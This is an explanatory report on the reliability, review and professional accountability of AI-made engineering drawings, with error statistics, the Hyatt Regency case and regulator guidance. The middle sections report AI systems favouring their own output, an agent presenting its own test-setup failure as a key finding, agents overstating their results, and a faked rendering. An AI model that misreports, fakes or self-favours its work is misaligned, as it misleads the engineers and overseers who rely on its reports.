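0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13

Only 13 per cent of the drawings are free of errors, and the average drawing has two. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, 82 per cent are free of errors. For 95 out of 100 drawings to be free of errors, the system can make only about one error in 3,900 items.

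Published scores are far below that. In Kou and colleagues' mechanical drawing test, the best model correctly answered 91 per cent of the questions about dimensions and annotations. At that rate, it would get ten dimensions in a row right only 39 per cent of the time. Newer models probably read drawings better.

Real errors are often not independent. A model that mistakes a metric drawing for one in inches gets nearly every size wrong. The table shows four ways the same overall accuracy of 99 per cent could arise.

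| How the errors are spread | Drawings with no errors |
|---|---|
| Independently over all items | 13% |
| All in one drawing out of 10, with 20 errors each | 90% |
| All in one drawing out of 50, with 100 errors each | 98% |
| The same two items wrong on every drawing | 0% |

The last row describes a model that repeats the same error, such as always spacing the end turns of a spring evenly. A buyer who knows only the average accuracy can't tell which row applies.

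Clustered errors are also easier to find. If half of the 200 items are wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random will find at least one error 97 per cent of the time. If only two are wrong, the same spot check will find one 5 per cent of the time, and the Hyatt drawings would probably have passed such a check.

### What a clean record proves

If a company reports that its system has produced n designs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is because, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n.

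Thirty flawless designs therefore support a failure rate below 10 per cent, and 300 support a rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 flawless designs. If a thorough check takes an hour, one person would need about a year and a half to check them all. A single failure among n designs raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

The rule is too rough for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. By that formula, the results from the three devices that Claude designed with Diode Computers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent.

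The rule assumes that every trial resembles the later work and that someone would have detected any failure. If reviewers miss half of the faulty designs, 300 designs with no known fault support only a fault rate below 2 per cent. Results from 300 versions of one bracket are also weak evidence about gearboxes. The Hyatt walkways had stood for about 365 days, so the rule supports only a failure rate below 0.8 per cent a day. That figure is too low, because the walkways carried less load on most of those days than on the evening of the collapse.

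### Reviewers who trust the software

The number of errors left after a review depends partly on the reviewer's attention. People tend to accept the output of a system that is usually right without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. If 49 out of 50 drawings need no changes, the reviewer is rarely rewarded by finding an error, and a careless approval has the same result as a careful one on nearly every drawing.

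Even the best of the San Diego machining students missed about half of the faults, although they all knew there were some. A reviewer at work doesn't know whether there are any, but an experienced machinist would probably have found more than the students did. The students who had trained with the AI assistant did better on average, which suggests that working with AI doesn't have to make people worse reviewers if they regularly correct its mistakes.

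### Models that judge their own work

A model that checks its own work doesn't get tired as human reviewers do, but it may favor its own output. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and people graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. These were research and office tasks rather than engineering drawings, but if the preference carries over, a model that compares its own drawing with an engineer's corrected version could choose the uncorrected one.

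Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

A model can also mistake its own error for a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only its summary would have had no reason to doubt the finding. An engineering agent could make the same mistake by holding a bracket in the wrong place in a simulation and reporting that the bracket is weak.

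Owen and Bye (2026) answer the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one researchers had recently published, and the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gains.

A second AI agent can act as the critic instead. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including CAD and architecture, and people judge the results against a professional's work. According to The Decoder, in the latest round a second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of the projects. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how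 much the critic helped, but even with the critic, most of the work was below professional quality.

The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.5 produced a faked rendering in this test. The picture looked fine, so catching the fake required opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The AI judges in Autodesk's editing test also worked from pictures, and they agreed poorly with the experts about which edits to accept.

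### Why a second checker may miss the same error

Adding checkers helps most when they miss different errors. If each checker misses 20 per cent of the errors in a drawing and their misses are independent, two checkers together miss 4 per cent. But if half of each checker's misses are errors that none of them can detect, for example because the necessary information is on another sheet, at least 10 per cent of the errors will remain however many checkers are added.

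| Number of checkers | Errors missed if the misses are independent | Errors missed if half of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

In the last column, no number of similar checkers can bring the figure below 10 per cent. The three stamps on the Hyatt drawings may be an example. Three people who each check that the parts are listed and the sizes are legible provide little more protection than one. A reviewer may also relax after seeing two other signatures.

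Running the same model several times has this weakness, as Mahmud found when majority votes failed to improve reviews of chip code. A model from another company is trained differently and won't make all the same mistakes. But it has probably learned from many of the same textbooks and public CAD files, and given the same blurred scan, it may misread a digit in the same way.

A fixed check applies its rule to every connection on every sheet, and neither fatigue nor a confident summary affects the result. It fails in a different way, by missing anything its rules or input leave out. A program that adds up the load on each nut would have caught the Hyatt error if someone had entered the second-floor walkway as hanging from the fourth-floor beam. If the entry still described one long rod, the program would have passed the connection at 90 kN every time.

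A human reviewer can notice that the entry is wrong, and may also know things that drawings don't show, such as that hotel guests will gather on a walkway to watch a dance below. But human reviewers are less consistent than software, and they miss more when they are tired or rushed, or when they trust the person who drew the sheet. A design team therefore gains more from pairing a load calculation with a person who checks its assumptions than from having a second person read the same sheet.

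### Whether machine checking lowers the total

People drew and reviewed the Hyatt drawings, so the fair comparison for an AI-assisted design office is an ordinary office that makes ordinary mistakes. Software can repeat every check after every revision with almost no extra work. That would have been valuable in Kansas City, where the fatal change came after the original design was approved.

Suppose a drawing starts with two errors on average and a human reviewer finds half of them. The table shows what happens when software checks the drawing first, if the software and the reviewer miss errors independently.

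| Errors the software finds | Errors the reviewer then finds | Errors left per drawing | Drawings with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 50% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.6 | 53% |

In the third row, the reviewer checks less carefully because the software has already checked the sheet, and the drawings end up slightly worse than with no software. In the last row, the reviewer is just as careless, but the software finds enough errors to make up for it. Checking software can therefore do harm if it makes reviewers less careful and finds too few errors to compensate.

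AI checkers may well move from the weak group to the strong one. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in eight months. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. But on the remaining tasks, the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements, and a person still had to find and fix each mistake.

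An office can estimate which row of the table applies to it by planting a few errors in drawings before review and counting how many the software and the reviewer each find. The result is probably optimistic, because Mahmud's models missed real bugs about three times as often as artificial ones. Some of the planted errors should be like the one in the Hyatt rods, where every part looks right but the parts are connected wrongly.

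## Who signs an AI-made drawing: the engineer's seal and tool rules

Engineering regulators and professional bodies in North America and Europe agree that an engineer who signs an AI-made drawing is responsible for its errors, as if a person had drawn it. They have not settled how much the engineer must do before signing, including whether checking the finished drawing is enough. The engineers who approved the Hyatt Regency drawings lost their licences, and the reasons apply to AI-made drawings too.

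### What the seal commits an engineer to

Each licensed engineer in the United States has a seal, a personal stamp that counts as a signature. State law decides which drawings need a seal, mainly those for buildings, bridges and other works that could endanger the public. Engineers may seal only work over which they had responsible charge, meaning the legal duty to direct and control it.

G.C.E. International did the structural engineering for the Hyatt. Its president, Jack Gillum, sealed the structural drawings, and an employee, Daniel Duncan, ran the project. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found grounds to discipline both men and the firm, and Missouri's licensing board revoked all three licences. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Wisconsin's Examining Board of Architects,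 Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) accepted Gillum's surrender of his registration there.

Duncan told the architects that the two-rod design was safe without doing the calculations to check. When a technician asked him about the change, he said that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". Gillum sealed the drawing of the connections without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. He was also responsible for Duncan's faults, because under Missouri law a seal covered the whole engineering project unless the engineer attached a signed statement limiting it, which Gillum had not done.

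The engineers argued that the steel fabricator customarily designs such connections. The court ruled that custom can't override the law and that an engineer can't delegate the responsibility. An engineer who leaves a connection to an AI model would presumably still be responsible for it.

The court also held that the board could discipline the engineers whether or not anything had collapsed, because they had failed in their duty when they approved the design. But an ordinary mistake was not enough for gross negligence, which required "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". An engineer who makes a slip when calculating the load on an AI-drawn bracket would probably keep the licence, while one who seals the drawing without calculating anything might lose it.

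Many drawings never get a seal. Missouri law at the time exempted a manufacturer's own employees when their engineering related to its products. A bolt plate drawn in a factory's design office might therefore carry only the drafter's initials, and the company would be responsible for it.

### The ethics opinion on Engineer A

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies the society's code of ethics to anonymous cases. The board can't revoke a licence, but its Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, is one of the most detailed opinions so far on AI-made drawings. NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced it in September 2025 as one of five new cases.

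Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review A's work had retired. A used AI software for both jobs and did not tell the client.

| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI software produced | A first draft of the text | Preliminary plans and specifications |
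| What Engineer A checked | Key facts against journal articles, and phrasing against existing texts | A quick look, with some changes to suit the site |
| What the client found | A very polished introduction, and minor edits needed elsewhere | Misaligned dimensions, and missing safety features that local rules required |
| The board's conclusion | Partly ethical, partly unethical | Unethical |

The board considered whether each use of AI was ethical and whether A had to disclose it. It approved of A's checking of the report but found two faults. A had put the client's information into an open AI tool without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public, and had left out the technical citations.

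On the design, the board found nothing wrong with using an AI drafting tool as such. It had accepted computer-drafted documents in a case from 1990, provided the engineer directed the work. A's fault was failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, but the conclusion treats the design as sealed too.)

The board contrasted A with an engineer in a 1998 case who had bought a CD-ROM that promised to let anyone design a highway by clicking on "Highways". That engineer offered design services without experience in the field, while A was competent but careless. The board compared using AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it.

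The opinion is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board describes the AI software's contribution as large enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit. But it concludes that A did not have to disclose this unless the contract required it, though it says engineers should consider doing so.

NSPE defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and excludes engineers who only review documents after somebody else has prepared them. Yet the board approved of A checking the report after the software had written it. The two positions are compatible if the board relied on A's earlier involvement, since A had observed the site for over a year, gathered the information and refined the prompts. An engineer who received finished AI-made plans from a stranger would have no such involvement, however carefully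 they read the plans.

### What regulators ask for

NCEES, the national council through which US state licensing boards coordinate, issued a position statement on AI in 2025 that leaves ultimate responsibility with the licensed professional. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to the state's licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but Idaho has not adopted it into law.

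The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) go further and require an engineer to be able to reproduce an AI program's output without any AI.

PEGNL, the engineering regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, accepts that engineers can't inspect the internal logic of most tools based on language models. In its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), it asks for more human review to compensate and tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers. For an AI that designs brackets, an engineer could request ten brackets whose stresses they have already calculated, then vary the arm length to find where the results go wrong. PEGNL does not accept software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings, and it lists submitting unverified AI drawings as final work as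 an example of inappropriate use.

Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026), from a federation of engineering bodies, sorts uses of AI by risk. Using AI to tidy up a report needs a basic review, while using it for anything that influences a design decision needs formal verification and an independent reviewer.

| Body | Before signing | Records and disclosure |
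|---|---|---|
| NCEES, as sent out by Idaho's board | Check results independently, and stay within your own competence | Document methods, data sources and assumptions |
| North Carolina's board | Be able to reproduce the output without AI | Keep inputs, outputs, calculations and drawings |
| PEGNL | Verify independently, with extra review for opaque tools | Record the tool's version and the checks, and tell clients when AI materially influences the work |
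| Engineers Europe | For design decisions, verify formally and get an independent review | Trace results to their sources and document the use of AI |

PEGNL is stricter about disclosure than NSPE's board. The records also matter if somebody complains. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output, rather than whether the engineer used AI at all. She recommends starting with office tasks such as scheduling before using AI on anything that needs a seal.

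PEGNL leaves the courts to decide civil liability for damage and advises engineers to address it in their contracts. The people behind the software could also bear responsibility. NSPE (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

### How safety standards decide whether to trust a tool

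Industries that build safety-critical products have a method for deciding how far to trust software. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a software vendor's glossary, describes the method in ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It starts with whether a fault in the tool could put a safety-relevant error into the product or hide an existing one, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect the tool's errors.

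Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the grades. A tool gets impact level TI1 only if its users can argue that it could do neither kind of harm, and TI2 otherwise. The detection grade is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. The two grades together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TCL1 tool needs no special evidence, but the team has to qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, which involves showing that it is reliable enough for this particular use.

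ISO 26262 doesn't cover a plain steel bracket, but the same questions work for it. An AI that drafts the shelf bracket with the 6 mm arm could make the arm 3 mm thick, and an AI that checks the drawing could approve a 3 mm arm that somebody else drew. Both are therefore TI2, and the result depends on what else the design office does to prevent or catch such errors.

| What the AI does | Other checks on the arm's thickness | Detection | Result |
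|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the bracket | An engineer measures the model and recalculates the stress | TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| Drafts the bracket | An engineer looks at a picture of it | TD3 | TCL3, qualification |
| Checks an engineer's bracket | A second engineer calculates the stress anyway | TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| Checks an engineer's bracket | None, because the AI's approval replaced the second engineer | TD3 | TCL3, qualification |

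An office is most likely to overlook the last row, because the AI never changes the design and seems harmless. The grade also applies to one kind of error at a time. The calculation in the first row would catch a thin arm but not a sharp inside corner that cracks after months of vibration, so the drafting AI is still at TCL3 for the corner.

Other standards use similar criteria but classify tools differently. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) notes the lack of a common approach. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates tools whose output can end up in the product (class T3) from tools that can only miss a fault (class T2). By analogy, the drafting AI is T3 and the checking AI is T2. In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool. Its companion for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires qualification when a team uses a tool to eliminate,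 reduce or automate a required step and doesn't verify the output. The requirements are strictest for tools that could insert an error. For the most critical software, they are also stricter for a checking tool if the team uses its results to justify skipping another step.

Qualifying an AI model would be difficult. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* lists what a team has to specify at the start under ISO 26262, including the exact tool, its configuration, its use and the environment it runs in. If a vendor updates its model every few weeks, each version is a different tool, and the team would have to collect thousands of flawless designs again to support a very low failure rate. For most offices, it is cheaper to keep later checks strong enough that the AI doesn't need to be trustworthy.

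### Machinery and buildings

European law holds the manufacturer responsible for machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the consolidated text of May 2026, applies from 20 January 2027, and the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then.

Suppose a company sells a conveyor on which a bracket holds the safety guard. Under the new regulation, it must assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse, and eliminate or reduce them. It must keep the design drawings and its calculation and test results for at least ten years, and declare on its "sole responsibility" that the conveyor meets the requirements. A company that sells a machine under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if it had somebody else design it, so it is still responsible for a bracket drafted by an AI service. The regulation does not require the person who signs the declaration for the company to be a licensed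 engineer.

The regulation's rules on AI concern AI inside the machine, such as a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand. Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour need an outside assessment. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), is relevant here too. It requires the European Commission to add further requirements for such systems to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

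AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience doesn't count as a safety function, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The UK government expects few current machines to have AI that counts as one. An AI program that drafted the guard's bracket is not part of the conveyor, so these rules don't cover it, but the manufacturer still has its ordinary duty to design a safe machine.

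US states usually require a licensed architect or engineer to seal building drawings, although many exempt small houses. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that the national council of architects' licensing boards adopted a position on AI after a workshop in 2024, under which the architect stays in control of the work and accountable for it. Gallagher's experiment with AI-made house drawings comes close to this, because he supplied the sketches and corrected the drafts over several rounds.

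### Whether checking the finished drawing is enough

One view is that a licensed engineer's review is enough. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised in 2024 that its licensees may use AI software as a tool if they oversee and review the work. Engineers have long sealed drawings made by junior colleagues and relied on simulation programs whose code they have never read. An engineer can calculate the stress in the shelf bracket in four lines, whether a person or an AI drew it.

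The Florida Board of Professional Engineers asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produced. One reason for doubt is that a finished drawing doesn't show which alternatives the designer rejected, or why. A junior colleague can explain those choices, while an AI model's explanation may not match how it reached the result. Boards have also objected to late review of human work. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E. v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer had reviewed, modified and sealed plans whose preparation he had not supervised. The licensing board sought to discipline him, although nobody argued that his final plans were substandard.

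Defenders of review can argue that AI makes it easier for engineers to be involved early. An engineer can set the loads and limits in advance, approve the concept, and examine each stage as the model works, as NSPE's board recommends for interns.

The size of a drawing set is harder to deal with. If an AI agent produces 60 sheets, each with 200 dimensions, notes and symbols, checking all 12,000 items at 30 seconds each takes 100 hours. An engineer with one eight-hour day can check 8 per cent of them. If the agent then revises the set, any sheet may have changed. Software can reduce the work by listing the changes and running fixed rule checks, and the engineer can concentrate on the parts whose failure would hurt someone. Critics can reply that the engineer must first know which parts those are, and that at the Hyatt the dangerous change looked like a minor convenience for the fabricator.

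North Carolina's rule on reproducing the output would prevent engineers from signing what they don't understand, but it may also exclude good designs. An AI agent redesigned a stent and reduced its strain much more than the conventional program Tosca did. An engineer using Tosca probably could not have produced the agent's design, but could have confirmed the lower strain with a separate simulation. The rule would forbid signing the better stent if "reproducing" means arriving at the same shape, but would allow it if confirming the result by other means is enough. The second reading would still exclude drawings that nobody has checked.

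The second reading seems better. Engineers can test a bracket or a stent without knowing how the model arrived at it, so the model's opacity is manageable as long as an independent test exists for each serious way the design could fail. But an engineer who has no time to read the sheets can't test them, and should refuse to seal the set or, where state law allows, seal only the sheets they have verified.

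The seal doesn't stop a client in a hurry from looking for another engineer who will sign, because it mainly determines who answers for the drawing afterwards. Gillum's connection drawing was small and clear enough to check, but he sealed it without checking it. Record-keeping rules like North Carolina's would at least make such a seal easier to challenge before a collapse, because an inspector could ask for the calculation behind each critical connection and discover if one was missing.
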